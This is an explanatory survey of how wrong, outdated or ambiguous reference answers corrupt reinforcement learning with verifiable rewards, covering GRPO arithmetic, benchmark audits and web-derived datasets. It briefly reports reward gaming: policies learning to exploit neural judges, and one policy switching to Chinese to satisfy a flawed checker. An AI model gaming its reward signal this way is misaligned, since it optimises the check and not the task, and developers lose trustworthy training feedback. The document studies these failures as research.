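# Errors and noise in reference answers used as reinforcement learning targets

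## How a reference answer becomes a reward, and how it can be wrong

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on questions that come with a stored answer. The model attempts a question, a program compares its final answer with the stored one, and a match earns a reward. Training then makes rewarded responses more likely. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) trace the name to a training recipe called Tülu 3 and credit the model DeepSeek-R1 with making the method popular. Most open reasoning models now rely on RLVR. Comparing two short answers takes little computation, and no human has to read the response.

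The reward depends on the stored answer, called the reference answer. People write references by hand, copy them from websites, or have another model extract them from longer solutions, and some are wrong. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the training algorithm behind most of this work, noted that existing methods rely fully on the reward. Yet about 20% of the labels are incorrect even in PRM800K, a set of mathematical reasoning steps that well-trained annotators labeled carefully. Researchers disagree about how much damage such errors do. Some experiments found that models learn nearly as well from heavily corrupted rewards as from clean ones, while others found large losses. The kind of error in the reward explains much of the disagreement.

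### From question to reward

The policy is the model being trained. For each question, it writes several complete responses, called rollouts, with some randomness in the choice of words so that the responses differ. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 rollouts per question, and *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) used 16.

A checker then finds the final answer in each rollout and decides whether it matches the reference. The checker may be a set of string rules, a symbolic algebra program, or another language model. For math problems, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) required the policy to put its final answer in a fixed format, such as inside a box, and used a rule to compare it with the reference. The developers did not use neural networks to judge reasoning tasks because they had observed that policies learn to game such judges in large-scale training.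 Usually, a matching rollout gets a reward of 1 and any other rollout gets 0.

The reward alone does not settle what the policy learns. Under group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm from *DeepSeekMath*, a rollout's score depends on how the other rollouts for the same question did. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the advantage:

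advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes a rollout more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Every token in the response gets the same advantage, so training reinforces or discourages the reasoning along with the final line. GRPO limits how far the policy can benefit from moving in one update, and it penalizes the policy for drifting from a frozen copy of the starting model. PPO, an older algorithm, needed a second network to predict the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, so what the policy learns from a question depends on the rewards of only a handful of rollouts.

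With rewards of 0 and 1, if a share p of the group earns the reward, the formula gives each rewarded rollout an advantage of √((1−p)/p) and each unrewarded one −√(p/(1−p)). The rarer a match is, the more strongly training reinforces each rollout that achieves it. This is sensible when the reference is right, since a rare success on a hard question deserves attention, but a rare match to a wrong reference gets the same strong reinforcement.

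### One question with the wrong answer attached

Suppose a question's true answer is 12 but its reference answer is 15. The policy produces eight rollouts, of which five end in 12, two in 15 and one in 9. The checker works perfectly, so it gives a reward of 1 to the two rollouts that match the reference and 0 to the other six. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. The two matching rollouts therefore get an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.43, or about +1.73, while the other six, including the five correct ones, get about −0.58.

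| Final answer | Rollouts | Advantage with reference 15 (wrong) | Advantage with reference 12 (right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 | −0.58 | +0.77 |
| 15 | 2 | +1.73 | −1.29 |
| 9 | 1 | −0.58 | −1.29 |

The policy produced the correct answer, 12, five times and the incorrect reference answer, 15, only twice, but the update makes 15 more likely and 12 less likely. The five correct derivations receive the same negative advantage as the 9. The advantage for each 15 is also more than twice what each 12 would have received under the correct reference, because fewer rollouts share it. If only one of the eight rollouts had ended in 15, its advantage would have been +2.65. Some variants of the algorithm produce smaller advantages. Dr. GRPO, for instance, omits the division by the standard deviation, which would give +0.75 and −0.25 here, but the direction of the update stays the same.

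Rewarding an incorrect answer is a false positive, and refusing reward to a correct one is a false negative. In the example, the wrong reference causes two false positives and five false negatives, and only the 9 is graded correctly. Papers usually report these errors as rates. Here the false positive rate is two-thirds, since two of the three incorrect answers are rewarded, and the false negative rate is 100%, since all five correct answers are refused reward.

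Now suppose that none of the eight rollouts gives the answer 15. Every reward equals the group mean of zero, so every advantage is zero. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) The rewards from these eight rollouts therefore give the policy nothing to learn from. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) makes the general point that the spread of rewards within a group drives the update, regardless of how many rollouts were wrong.

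*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes active from inactive wrong references. A wrong reference is active if the policy has some probability of producing the same wrong answer, and inactive if that probability is zero. An active reference steers the policy towards the error, while an inactive one only wastes computing and data.

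The definition is too sharp in practice, since a language model gives nearly every string some tiny probability. The effect depends on whether the wrong answer appears in a group. If each rollout has a 1% chance of ending in 15, a group of eight contains at least one such rollout about 8% of the time; at a 10% chance, the figure is 57%. The status of a reference can also change during training because the policy changes. Once all eight rollouts end in 15, every reward is 1 and the advantages are zero again, so the policy has fully learned the error and the rewards on this question do nothing to correct it.

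Common data filters remove many inactive wrong references but can miss active ones. The pipeline in *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025) drops mathematics problems on which a fairly strong model fails all eight attempts, partly to remove noise. It then drops problems on which a smaller model's eight attempts are all right or all wrong. Such a filter also removes some questions that are merely hard. An active wrong reference can pass because a few attempts agree with it, making the question look suitably difficult. Filtering may therefore lower the noise rate, the share of training questions with a wrong reference, while keeping the errors that influence training.

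### How references go wrong

A reference is wrong if it does not correctly answer the question as written. The clearest cases are slips, and *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), which revised fifteen test sets, gives several. In SVAMP, a set of school arithmetic problems, Jake brings 6 balloons to the park and buys 3 more there. The question asks how many he brought, and the reference is 9 instead of 6. In the reading test DROP, a trade fair runs from 17 to 22 November, and the reference for its length is five days instead of six. A question in HotPotQA asks in which river a large African bovine bathes, and the reference is "Buffalo".

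These errors would probably affect training differently. A model can easily count 17 to 22 November as five days or add the 3 balloons to the 6, so a weak policy is likely to give those wrong answers and be rewarded for them. Hardly any model would name the buffalo when asked for a river, so that error is the least likely to do harm, and it is also easier to spot.

A reference answer can be correct when written and later become outdated. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) cites a question from the SelfAware test set about the most populated country in the world. The stored answer is China, but the current answer is India, so a model that answers "India" is marked wrong. If the question were used in training, a policy that learned mostly from older text could well answer "China" in some rollouts, and the outdated answer would be rewarded.

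Some questions are worded ambiguously or leave out necessary information. One problem in GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems, asks how many fish two people caught when their catch includes starfish, sea horses and clownfish. The reference answer, 32, counts everything, but a solver who excludes the starfish because they are not fish gets 17. Another problem says that Steve eats six tomatoes a day, twice as many as his girlfriend, and asks how many vines he needs. The reference answer is 21, which assumes he feeds them both, but he needs only 14 if he grows tomatoes just for himself. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) describes medical questions that ask for the "second most common" something without naming a place or a year, and others that refer to a photograph that is not included.

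Whether to call such a reference wrong is partly a matter of judgement, since the answer of 21 vines is defensible on one reading. Either way, training consistently discourages a policy from taking the other reading. Some questions have no sensible reading as written. One SVAMP question has a grasshopper that jumps two inches farther than the grasshopper, and its reference fits the question the writer presumably meant to ask.

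An incomplete reference contains only one of several valid answers. If a question asks for an integer whose square is 49 and the stored answer is 7, a policy that answers −7 is right but gets no reward. Because the stored answer is itself correct, the reference causes false negatives but doesn't reward incorrect answers. Zhu and Kang examined a set of supposedly incorrect answers to mathematics problems and found that many were valid alternatives.

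Finally, a correct answer can be attached to the wrong question, or to only part of one. Large training sets are usually built by automatic pipelines. For DeepScaleR, a collection of roughly 40,000 mathematics problems, a Gemini model extracted the answers, and questions that a symbolic algebra program could not evaluate were removed, according to *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025). Steps like these go wrong most easily on questions with several parts. If a problem asks for the perimeter of a field and then its area, and the pipeline keeps only one number, a policy that finishes with the other is marked wrong. *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) discarded multi-part questions from the OpenR1-Math collection because it was unclear which part the stored answer belonged to. *Big-Math* (2025) found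 a large proportion of such questions in its own sources and also removed them.

Mismatches occur outside mathematics too. *Vero* (2026), a training recipe for questions about images, removes items whose stored answer is of a different type from the one the question calls for. Truong and colleagues describe a Thai exam question that asks how many nouns are in a passage. The answer is seven, but the software that scanned the page misread the Thai numeral seven as a three, so the correct option was missing from the list. Some chemistry questions lost the correct option when somebody cut the choices from five to four.

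### Wrong references and faulty checkers

Zhu and Kang point out that the reward depends on both the annotation and the function that compares answers with it, and that either can fail. In the example above, the checker worked correctly but the reference was wrong. A checker can also fail when the reference is right. A string-matching checker, for example, may treat 1/2 and 0.5 as different. Truong and colleagues found a grader that accepted 7 but rejected 7.00 as the price of some popsicles and ice cream, although the prices in the question were written with cents. Checkers can also reward wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi report on one chain of checks that accepts answers off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or more. On their reading of the literature, rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, while language models used as judges more often err by accepting incorrect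 ones.

A wrong reference answer stays with its question, so every rollout in every pass through the data is graded against the same error. The correct answer is marked wrong however the policy writes it. If the reference is 15 and the correct answer is 12, for example, writing 12 in a different format won't earn the reward. When the problem is a checker that is too strict about format, the policy can often learn to write answers that pass. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which the policy began answering in Chinese because the checker rejected correct answers in English.

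A wrong reference also rewards a specific wrong answer, such as 15 on one question or "Buffalo" on another. Scattered reference errors therefore don't give the policy a single strategy that works on every question, as a faulty checker does if it accepts any answer containing a certain keyword. But reference errors can share a pattern. Truong and colleagues found many GSM8K references that treat compound growth as linear, and a policy could in principle learn to make the same mistake generally.

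*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) describes this difference as one between random and systematic errors. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the response is truly correct, and systematic if it also depends on what the question and the response contain. The standard model of random error is a checker that flips its verdict with a fixed probability. Suppose a checker with the right reference flips a quarter of its verdicts at random. On the eight rollouts above, it would reward an average of 3.75 of the five correct answers and 0.75 of the three incorrect ones. This signal is weaker but still favours 12, and different verdicts are flipped on the next pass. With 15 as the reference, the signal favours 15 on every pass.

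Random error rates stay constant throughout training, as Egashira and colleagues note, but systematic error rates can change as the policy changes. On the example question, the false positive rate starts at two in three and rises towards one as 15 replaces the other incorrect answers. Wrong references are therefore systematic errors, which matters because most of the theory starts from the random case.

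A bad reference is easy to distinguish from a bad checker when answers are single numbers, but harder when they are free-form. *ASyMOB* (2025), a test of symbolic algebra, reports a problem from the OlympiadBench collection whose full solution correctly ends in y = ½√x, but whose final-answer field reads "½, √x", with a stray comma. A strict program will reject every correct response to that problem. A language model acting as judge might ignore the comma, in which case the faulty reference does no harm.

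Zhu and Kang found both faults in their set of supposedly incorrect answers, and discarded 16.4% of the set because those answers were in fact correct. References that gave only one of several valid answers affected 9.0% of the set, and weak comparison of equivalent forms explained most of the other discarded answers. The repairs are partly interchangeable, since one can add the missing variants to the reference or loosen the checker until it accepts them. For some questions, neither repair can ever be completed. One question in the reading test SQuAD2.0 is what the Edict did for Huguenots in France. No list of acceptable sentences could be complete, so the quality of that reference depends on which answers the checker accepts as equivalent to it.

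## Audits of benchmarks and expert-written answers

The most thorough checks of stored answers have been on benchmarks, the fixed question sets that researchers use to compare models. Benchmarks are small enough for specialists to work through, and people have a reason to check them because errors distort published scores. These checks matter for training because developers reuse benchmark questions and answers. Big-Math took some of its problems from GSM8K and MATH, two benchmarks that include training sets, and other groups translate or extend existing benchmarks. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic language models, cites an Arabic version of GSM8K in which one reference solution miscounts the coins in its own question. However, errors in a benchmark do not always carry over to sets derived from it. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026), a study of decisions made from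 shortened reasoning, cautions that errors in the exam collection MMLU do not establish errors in the questions it uses from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor.

Benchmarks also show how often specialists make mistakes when accuracy is the main goal. Many training datasets get less checking. Benchmark error rates do not apply directly to these datasets, however, because benchmark builders look for hard questions, and some select questions in ways that pick up wrong reference answers.

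### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) contains 2,500 very hard questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI assembled it from questions written by outside specialists. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) report in *Humanity's Last Exam* that the organizers first tested each submission on several leading models. Only questions that the models failed, about 13,000 out of more than 70,000 attempts, went on to human expert reviewers. The organizers did not expect reviewers to verify the full solution if that would take more than five minutes, so a question could enter the set even if only its author had worked out the answer.

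In July 2025 FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI tools for science, checked the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam against the literature. It reported that 29 ± 3.7% of the questions had answers that conflicted with published findings. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* describes the method as a combination of human review and AI analysis. An answer based on its author's laboratory experience can conflict with the literature and still be right.

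Phan and colleagues later estimated that experts disagreed with the stored answer on 15.4% of questions in the public set. Students from leading American universities worked through samples of 200 questions in full, and organizers, question writers and checkers discussed each suspected error until they agreed. They also reported a separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions, with several experts per question, which found a rate of about 18%. That rate would have been 25% if the reviewers had flagged every question on which a single expert dissented.

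The reviewing rule therefore explains most of the difference between 18% and FutureHouse's 29%. Neither rule is obviously better. A lone dissenter may not know the decades-old paper that supports the stored answer, and Phan and colleagues saw cases of this kind. But a majority can also outvote the one reviewer who knows the subfield. Question writers, who have a stake in their own answers, took part in the discussions in the audit of the public set.

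In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) reviewed all 2,500 HLE questions. They kept 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain. The last two groups make up 73% of the questions, but this is not the share with wrong answers, because the team also judged the question itself and the rationale (the author's worked solution). They kept a question unchanged only if they had positive evidence that it was sound. Outside specialists gave a verdict on each part, several models attempted each question eight times, and internal experts made the final decision. Two independent teams then proposed repairs to the faulty questions. Questions went into the uncertain group if they depended on unusual assumptions, unresolved disagreements or expertise the team lacked.

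Among the 1,832 questions that the team did not keep unchanged, most question texts and about half of the answers were valid, but the rationales were weaker, with more invalid than valid. If roughly 900 of those answers are valid, then together with the 668 questions kept unchanged, about 1,570 of the 2,500 stored answers passed, and some 37% were either wrong or impossible to verify. Among the 1,832, reviewers judged 36.8% of the mathematics answers and 38.2% of the biology and medicine answers invalid, and left few undecided in those fields. In physics, engineering and the humanities, they could not determine whether roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the answers were valid.

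Another estimate comes from model scores on the text-only questions, which Zhai and colleagues measured before and after revision. GPT-5.2 gained 9.95 points on the full set and 38.04 points on the questions whose text or answer the team had changed. If its accuracy on all other questions stayed the same, the changed questions make up 9.95 ÷ 38.04, or 26%, of the set. The results for Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1 also give 26%, which suggests that the assumption is sound. If so, about 650 of the 2,500 questions received a new text or answer, and the other 490 or so revisions repaired only the rationale. Defects in the rationale would not harm RLVR, which never uses it. The 26% also includes repairs to the wording or notation of questions, so the team corrected a smaller share of the answers. Some of the 689 uncertain questions must have wrong answers too, but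 their number is unknown.

| Audit of HLE | Questions | What counts against a question | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Text-only chemistry and biology | Answer conflicts with published literature | 29% |
| Phan and colleagues | Sample of the public set | Experts disagree with the answer after discussion | 15.4% |
| Phan and colleagues | Biology, chemistry and health | Reviewers jointly disagree with the answer | 18% |
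| Phan and colleagues | Biology, chemistry and health | One reviewer disagrees with the answer | 25% |
| Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 | Any part needed repair or remained in doubt | 73% |
| Zhai and colleagues | Text-only | Question or answer needed repair (derived from score changes) | 26% |

The evidence suggests that roughly 15% to 25% of HLE questions have wrong reference answers, with the higher rates in chemistry and biology. Zhai and colleagues found that incorrect answers make up most of the defects in the answer field in every subject, from about 70% in chemistry to 97% in biology and medicine. The rest are incomplete, vague or badly formatted answers.

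Some of these errors are simple. One question describes a complete palsy of the oculomotor nerve, which moves the eye. The stored answer for the site of damage was the reticular formation, but the nerve's nucleus is in the midbrain. A mathematics question asks for the dimension of a space of differential forms on n-dimensional projective space. The auditors worked out small cases, found that the stored formula did not match, and replaced it with n(n+1)/2.

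Another error, which is easier to defend, concerns speculative decoding, in which a fast draft model proposes each token and a larger target model accepts it with probability min(1, P_target ÷ P_draft). The question asks for the expected acceptance rate when the same model is used as both draft and target. The ratio is then 1, so every token is accepted and the rate is 1. The stored answer was "less than 1", on the grounds that graphics chips use different routines for the two roles and produce slightly different numbers. A policy trained on a lot of text about real hardware could well give that answer, so this reference is more likely to be active than the one about the eye palsy.

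### Why hard question sets collect wrong answers

HLE's first filter probably raised the benchmark's error rate. It kept questions that models were marked wrong on, including any where the model was right and the stored answer was wrong.

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured the effect on ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs, because two teams had already relabeled its 50,000 validation images. The relation is:

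θ = πc ÷ f

Here π is the share of wrong labels before filtering, f is the share of all items that the filter keeps, c is the share of wrongly labeled items that it keeps, and θ is the share of wrong labels among the kept items. Filtering raises the error rate whenever c is larger than f. Wrong labels made up 11.1% of the images before filtering and 61% of the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers got wrong. By the formula, the filter kept about 21% of the wrongly labeled images (c) and less than 2% of the correctly labeled ones. Of the images kept, another 26% had a correct label but showed several objects, and only 11% were correctly labeled images of a single object, the hard cases a benchmark builder wants.

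The percentages for photographs may not hold for text questions, but the same formula applies. HLE's filter let through about 13,000 of 70,000 attempts, so f, the share that passed, is roughly 19%. If 3% of submissions had a wrong answer and the models never matched one, c would be 1, and wrong answers would make up 3 ÷ 19, or about 16%, of the questions that reached the human reviewers. The 3% is only an illustration, and some authors may have submitted the same question several times. Still, a rate like the 15.4% that Phan and colleagues reported could arise even if authors were careful.

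Human review after the filter can catch the errors it collects. For ImageNet-A, the builders kept photographs that a classifier had misread and then had people pick out the clear ones. Guo estimates that 10% of its labels are wrong, no more than in ImageNet itself, although that filter also restricted the classifier to 200 of the 1,000 classes, which weakens its tendency to collect errors. In ImageNet-Hard, by contrast, 32% of the images taken from ImageNet have no correct label. HLE's reviewers had less chance to catch the errors its filter had collected, because a reviewer can spot a mislabeled photograph in seconds but can rarely check a research-level derivation in five minutes.

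A wrong answer also survives the filter only if the filtering models failed to produce it, so similar models should rarely match most of the wrong references that remain. They still match some. On the HLE questions whose text or answer Zhai and colleagues later revised, their models matched the original answer 8% to 20% of the time.

### MMLU and other established test sets

Errors are less common in benchmarks whose builders did not select questions that models failed. MMLU collects multiple-choice exam questions from 57 subjects. Gema and colleagues had experts recheck 100 questions per subject for *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2025) and estimated that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain an error. Their corrected set is called MMLU-Redux. They counted a question as having an error if the option stored as correct was wrong, if the question or its options were unclear, or if it had no correct option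 or several. The errors were concentrated in some subjects, and 57% of the virology questions they examined had one.

In a preprint released in December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance identified wrong MMLU answer keys that an earlier expert review, MMLU-Redux, had missed. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), they ran twelve models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 5,406 MMLU questions and found 69 for which all twelve chose the same option and the key listed another. The key was wrong in all 63 cases that the researchers could resolve. Of those errors, 29 were new, since MMLU-Redux had covered only 34 of the disputed questions. One question asks what happens to US net exports and GDP when someone imports a Chinese-made entertainment system. The keyed answer is that both fall, but only net exports do, because the purchase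 adds to consumption the same amount that the import subtracts from net exports.

MMLU-Redux had already corrected 85 wrong keys in this set, so the 29 new ones bring the total to at least 114, or 2.1% of the questions. This percentage is a better guide than 6.49% to how often MMLU would reward the wrong option. Unanimous disagreement was a reliable sign of a wrong key, but it identified only 34 of the 85 known errors. In the other 51 cases, at least one model chose the stored option or the models split among the alternatives. The method is therefore worst at finding active wrong references.

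Vendrow and colleagues used a more sensitive rule to select questions for review in their platinum benchmarks, the revised test sets of *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* They inspected a question by hand if any of several leading models gave an answer that differed from the stored one. When they extended the work to all 1,319 test questions in GSM8K, this rule flagged 219. They found 99 of these sound, removed 110 as ambiguous or otherwise flawed, and corrected the stored answer in 10. About 9% of the set was therefore defective, but fewer than 1% of the questions were clear but had a wrong stored answer. Auditors of text-to-SQL sets, in which the stored answer is a database query, have found far higher rates.

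This line of work goes back to Northcutt and colleagues, who in 2021 examined ten widely used image, text and audio test sets. Software flagged suspicious labels, crowd workers confirmed about half of them as errors, and the average error rate was at least 3.3%. This figure is a lower bound because the crowd workers saw only what the software had flagged. For ImageNet this method gave about 6%, while the two full relabelings that Guo used give 11.1% and 15.7%. Full relabeling is also uncertain, since the two relabeling teams agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of the images.

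### Medicine, physics and graduate science

Audits in specialist fields increasingly rely on AI models as well as people. *From Small to Large* (2026), a comparison of twelve models on medical questions, used Claude Opus 5.5 to judge 612 answer keys. Claude received the question, the options and the key, but no model's answer, and had to answer the question itself before rating the key. A second review upheld 125 of its flags.

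The sample was far from random, and the auditor's flags stood much more often in some groups of questions than in others. It included 445 questions on which the four leading models disagreed with each other. The flags stood on 60 of these, of which 39 were ambiguous, 15 had an equally defensible alternative, 4 had a wrong key and 2 were outdated. Wrong or outdated keys therefore made up just over 1% of this group. The sample also included 107 questions that all twelve models had missed. On 94 of them, at least eight models agreed on the same non-key answer, and the flag stood on 59 of the 94. Guo describes the same pattern for photographs, where the key is more likely to be at fault when more models fail a question. An AI auditor may share the other models' blind spots, however, and the study offers its flags to clinicians for review, not as settled findings.

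*Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* reports a hand check of three disputed items from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The check found independent evidence that one item's label was wrong, that another item was ambiguous, and that the third repeats one of its incorrect options. The paper treats agreement among models on a different answer as a reason to check the label, not as proof of an error, because models can share gaps in knowledge or misread a question in the same way. Unanimous models were almost always right on MMLU, but much harder questions probably give them more chances to be wrong together.

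For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026), faculty and graduate researchers with expertise in each subfield reviewed physics questions, reference solutions and model responses from six benchmarks. Grading errors, incorrect references or ambiguous questions accounted for most of the responses initially marked incorrect. After the experts corrected references and repaired or dropped flawed questions, GPT-5.6-Sol's average score over four attempts rose from 47.3% to 78.7% on HLE's physics questions and from 61.0% to 87.2% on CMT-Benchmark, which covers condensed matter theory.

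These gains reflect grader errors and faulty questions as well as reference errors, and the corrected scores cover only the questions that the experts kept, so the gains do not measure how often references are wrong. The experts also saw the models' responses, which may have swayed some close decisions. Even so, the review suggests that specialists can settle many physics questions of the kind that Zhai and colleagues had to leave uncertain.

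The Jais developers used a stricter rule for removing items from 15 Arabic benchmark sets. Three language models judged each item, and the developers removed only the 5.3% that all three flagged. One of the faulty keys gives the number of NATO members as 15, when the alliance has 32. Requiring unanimity helps avoid removing sound questions but probably leaves some faulty ones in place, as it did on MMLU.

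### How high a score can go

Benchmark scores can be used to check the audits. Suppose a share e of the stored answers is wrong and the checker compares responses with them without error. A model that answers every question correctly will score 1 − e, because it will be marked wrong only where the stored answer is wrong. If a model scores higher, either it sometimes gives the wrong stored answer or the auditors counted too many answers as wrong. A model that matches a share m of the wrong answers can score at most 1 − e(1 − m).

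In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic (November 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% on HLE with tools. At most 25.8% of HLE's stored answers can therefore be wrong, not counting any wrong answers that the model matched. This rules out the reading of HLE-Verified in which all 1,832 questions outside the unchanged group had wrong answers. If they all did, a model that answered every question correctly would score only 27%, but Gemini 3 Pro had already reached 40% in Zhai and colleagues' tests.

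If FutureHouse's 29% error rate held for the whole exam, the ceiling would be 71%, three points below Fable's score. But FutureHouse examined only chemistry and biology, and other subjects may have fewer errors, so its estimate does not conflict with Fable's score. Scoring Fable separately on the chemistry and biology questions would test the 29% estimate. The 15.4% estimate gives a ceiling of about 85%, so the model's own mistakes would account for about ten points.

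Zhai and colleagues repaired 26% of the text-only questions, which implies a ceiling of 74% if all of those questions had wrong answers and Fable matched none of them. To reach its score under those conditions, Fable would have to be right on practically everything else, including hundreds of questions on which the auditors could not reach a verdict. More likely, many of the repairs concerned wording and left the stored answer usable, or Fable matches some of the wrong answers. If it matched 20% of them, about the highest rate in Zhai and colleagues' tests, the ceiling would rise to 79%. Fable could match a wrong answer without making the same mistake in reasoning, because HLE's questions and answers are public and a model could have been trained on them or found them with a search tool.

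HLE's makers have since issued a refined version, HLE-Diamond. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes it as 500 reasoning and 500 knowledge questions. The company, an independent tester of models, now includes it in its main index and lists the original HLE among its legacy tests. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on HLE-Diamond in the company's October 2026 results, so wrong reference answers that the model didn't match could make up at most 32% of the test. That bound is too loose to show much about whether the refinement worked, but it becomes useful as scores approach 100%. On 54 corrected problems from the physics benchmark CritPt, GPT-5.6-Sol solved 94.4% in at least one of four attempts, so at most three could have wrong reference answers that it never matched.

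If 10% of the reference answers in a training set are wrong and the policy's answers match the references on 95% of the questions, the policy is matching at least half of the wrong references.

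## Wrong, outdated and ambiguous answers in data taken from the web

Specialists can check every question in a benchmark of a few thousand, but training sets taken from the web contain hundreds of thousands or millions. WebInstruct consists of questions and answers that language models extracted from web pages. NaturalReasoning consists of 2.8 million questions that a model wrote after reading web pages. Both were first used mainly for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate written responses. RLVR requires more accurate answers, because the stored answer alone determines which responses are rewarded.

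### Choosing the pages

In *MAmmoTH2*, Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) built WebInstruct from Common Crawl, a large copy of the public web. They collected 100,000 exam problems from educational sites and trained a small classifier to tell them apart from random pages. They then had GPT-3.5 sort the websites the classifier found, retrained the classifier on the result, and had GPT-4 sort the sites again, which left 18 million pages. This process selects pages that look like exam material, but no step tests whether their answers are right.

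The team also trained one model on pairs from forums and another on pairs from educational sites. The model trained on educational pairs scored higher on four of five tests, including 58.0% against 51.0% on GSM8K, and 0.4 points lower on the fifth. Wrong forum answers may explain part of the gap, but so may differences in subject and style.

To select web pages for *NaturalReasoning*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, rate each page on several scales, including technical correctness. They prompted it for a reference answer if the page scored above zero for correctness and contained a clear problem. A page with "minor algebraic errors" still earns half a point, although one such error is enough to make a final answer wrong. The prompt also gives a point to pages on which several people propose and revise answers. This favours forum threads, where the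 model has to work out which proposed answer is correct.

### Reading the text

Textbooks and exam papers usually come as PDFs, so software has to recognise their characters and layout, unlike ordinary web pages, which are already text. *Scaling Physical Reasoning with the PHYSICS Dataset* (2025) describes text recognition that read the digit 3 as a 5. A mistake like this in the answer makes the reference wrong. A mistake in the question can also make the reference wrong for the problem the policy is given, but it is harder to notice because the stored answer is still correct for the original problem.

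Document-parsing software still introduced errors into the text it extracted in 2026. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) shows two examples from clean pages: a pressure value changed by six orders of magnitude, and an extra digit made a timeout ten times longer. In another case, the software relabelled an answer choice, which could make the letter stored as the reference answer point to the wrong option.

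Layout causes errors too. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) extracted 11,990 Ukrainian-language legal exam questions from PDFs. In 942 of them, the cell containing the question number was not extracted, so a simple parser would have merged two neighbouring questions. In 40 others, the parser dropped an option because the PDF spaced out the letters of the word "incorrect". After both faults were repaired, a check of the whole set confirmed the answer key for 98.4% of the questions. *JFinBench* (2026), a set of Japanese financial exam questions, reports that early versions of its pipeline mistook numbered conditions inside a problem for the answer options. *JMed48k* (2026), which covers Japanese medical licensing exams, reports 55 corrections made after comparing stored answers with the official keys.

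These error rates are low, but the builders worked from official exams and checked their results carefully. Problems on ordinary websites have no official key to check against. Su, Pan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Klear-Reasoner* that mathematics problems collected from the web and processed in this way can contain "substantial noise", though they give no error rate. To reduce the noise, they keep only the problems on which most of a strong model's attempts match the reference answer.

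### Extraction and rewriting by models

For WebInstruct, the language model Qwen-72B searched cleaned web pages for questions with answers and extracted roughly 5 million pairs from about 30% of the pages. Many of the answers had no explanation, so Qwen-72B and a Mixtral model rewrote the pairs and added steps leading to the given answer, which produced 10 million pairs. If the answer on the page was wrong, the rewriting could add a plausible derivation for it.

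Yue and colleagues had people compare 50 rewritten pairs with the extracted originals. Rewriting had improved 78% of them and introduced false content into 10%. Five errors in 50 are consistent with a true rate of about 3% to 22%. Yue and colleagues conclude that the data are "generally accurate with a low error rate", but this small sample is only weak evidence for that, and only for the rewriting step, because the 10% excludes errors that were already on the page.

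NaturalReasoning relies more on the model, because Llama 3.3 writes a new question that need not appear on the page. It also adds a reference answer when it judges that the page supports one, which it did for 81.68% of the questions. The question itself is therefore more likely to be wrong, and some of the examples Yuan and colleagues print are faulty. One asks how many of five cards with letters and numbers you must turn over to test a rule about vowels and odd numbers, but it omits which sides are showing, and the answer depends on that. Another asks roughly how many grapes go into a bottle of wine, given that yields vary, yet its reference is a single word or number. A question about an asteroid gives two angles as "?", probably because the original symbols were lost.

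Llama 3.3, which wrote the questions, also scored them for quality and rated 98% of them highly. The scores do not cover the reference answers.

Fan, Wang and Liu (2025), in *MegaScience*, consider references from the web increasingly unreliable because so much online text now comes from AI. *SUPERNOVA* (2026) also calls internet data potentially noisy, and uses human-annotated datasets instead. Both are general judgments of the source rather than error counts. Fan and colleagues turned to 12,800 university textbooks. Llama 3.3 extracted questions and answers from short chunks of text, and DeepSeek-V3 rewrote them using the source passage. Llama 3.3 then removed about 5% of the remaining pairs because the question still referred to missing material or the answer was contradictory, incomplete or invalid. A clear question with a coherent but wrong answer could pass this filter, so the 5% does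 not measure how many references were wrong.

### Reducing answers to a form a program can check

In *General-Reasoner*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) turned WebInstruct into WebInstruct-verified, a dataset for RLVR. They went back to the original web pages and dropped questions that had no clearly identifiable human-written answer. They then used Gemini 1.5 Pro to select about 1 million questions with short, checkable answers. They removed mathematics questions below university level and had Gemini 2.0 Flash attempt each remaining question eight times. They discarded questions on which all eight attempts failed or all eight succeeded, which left about 230,000.

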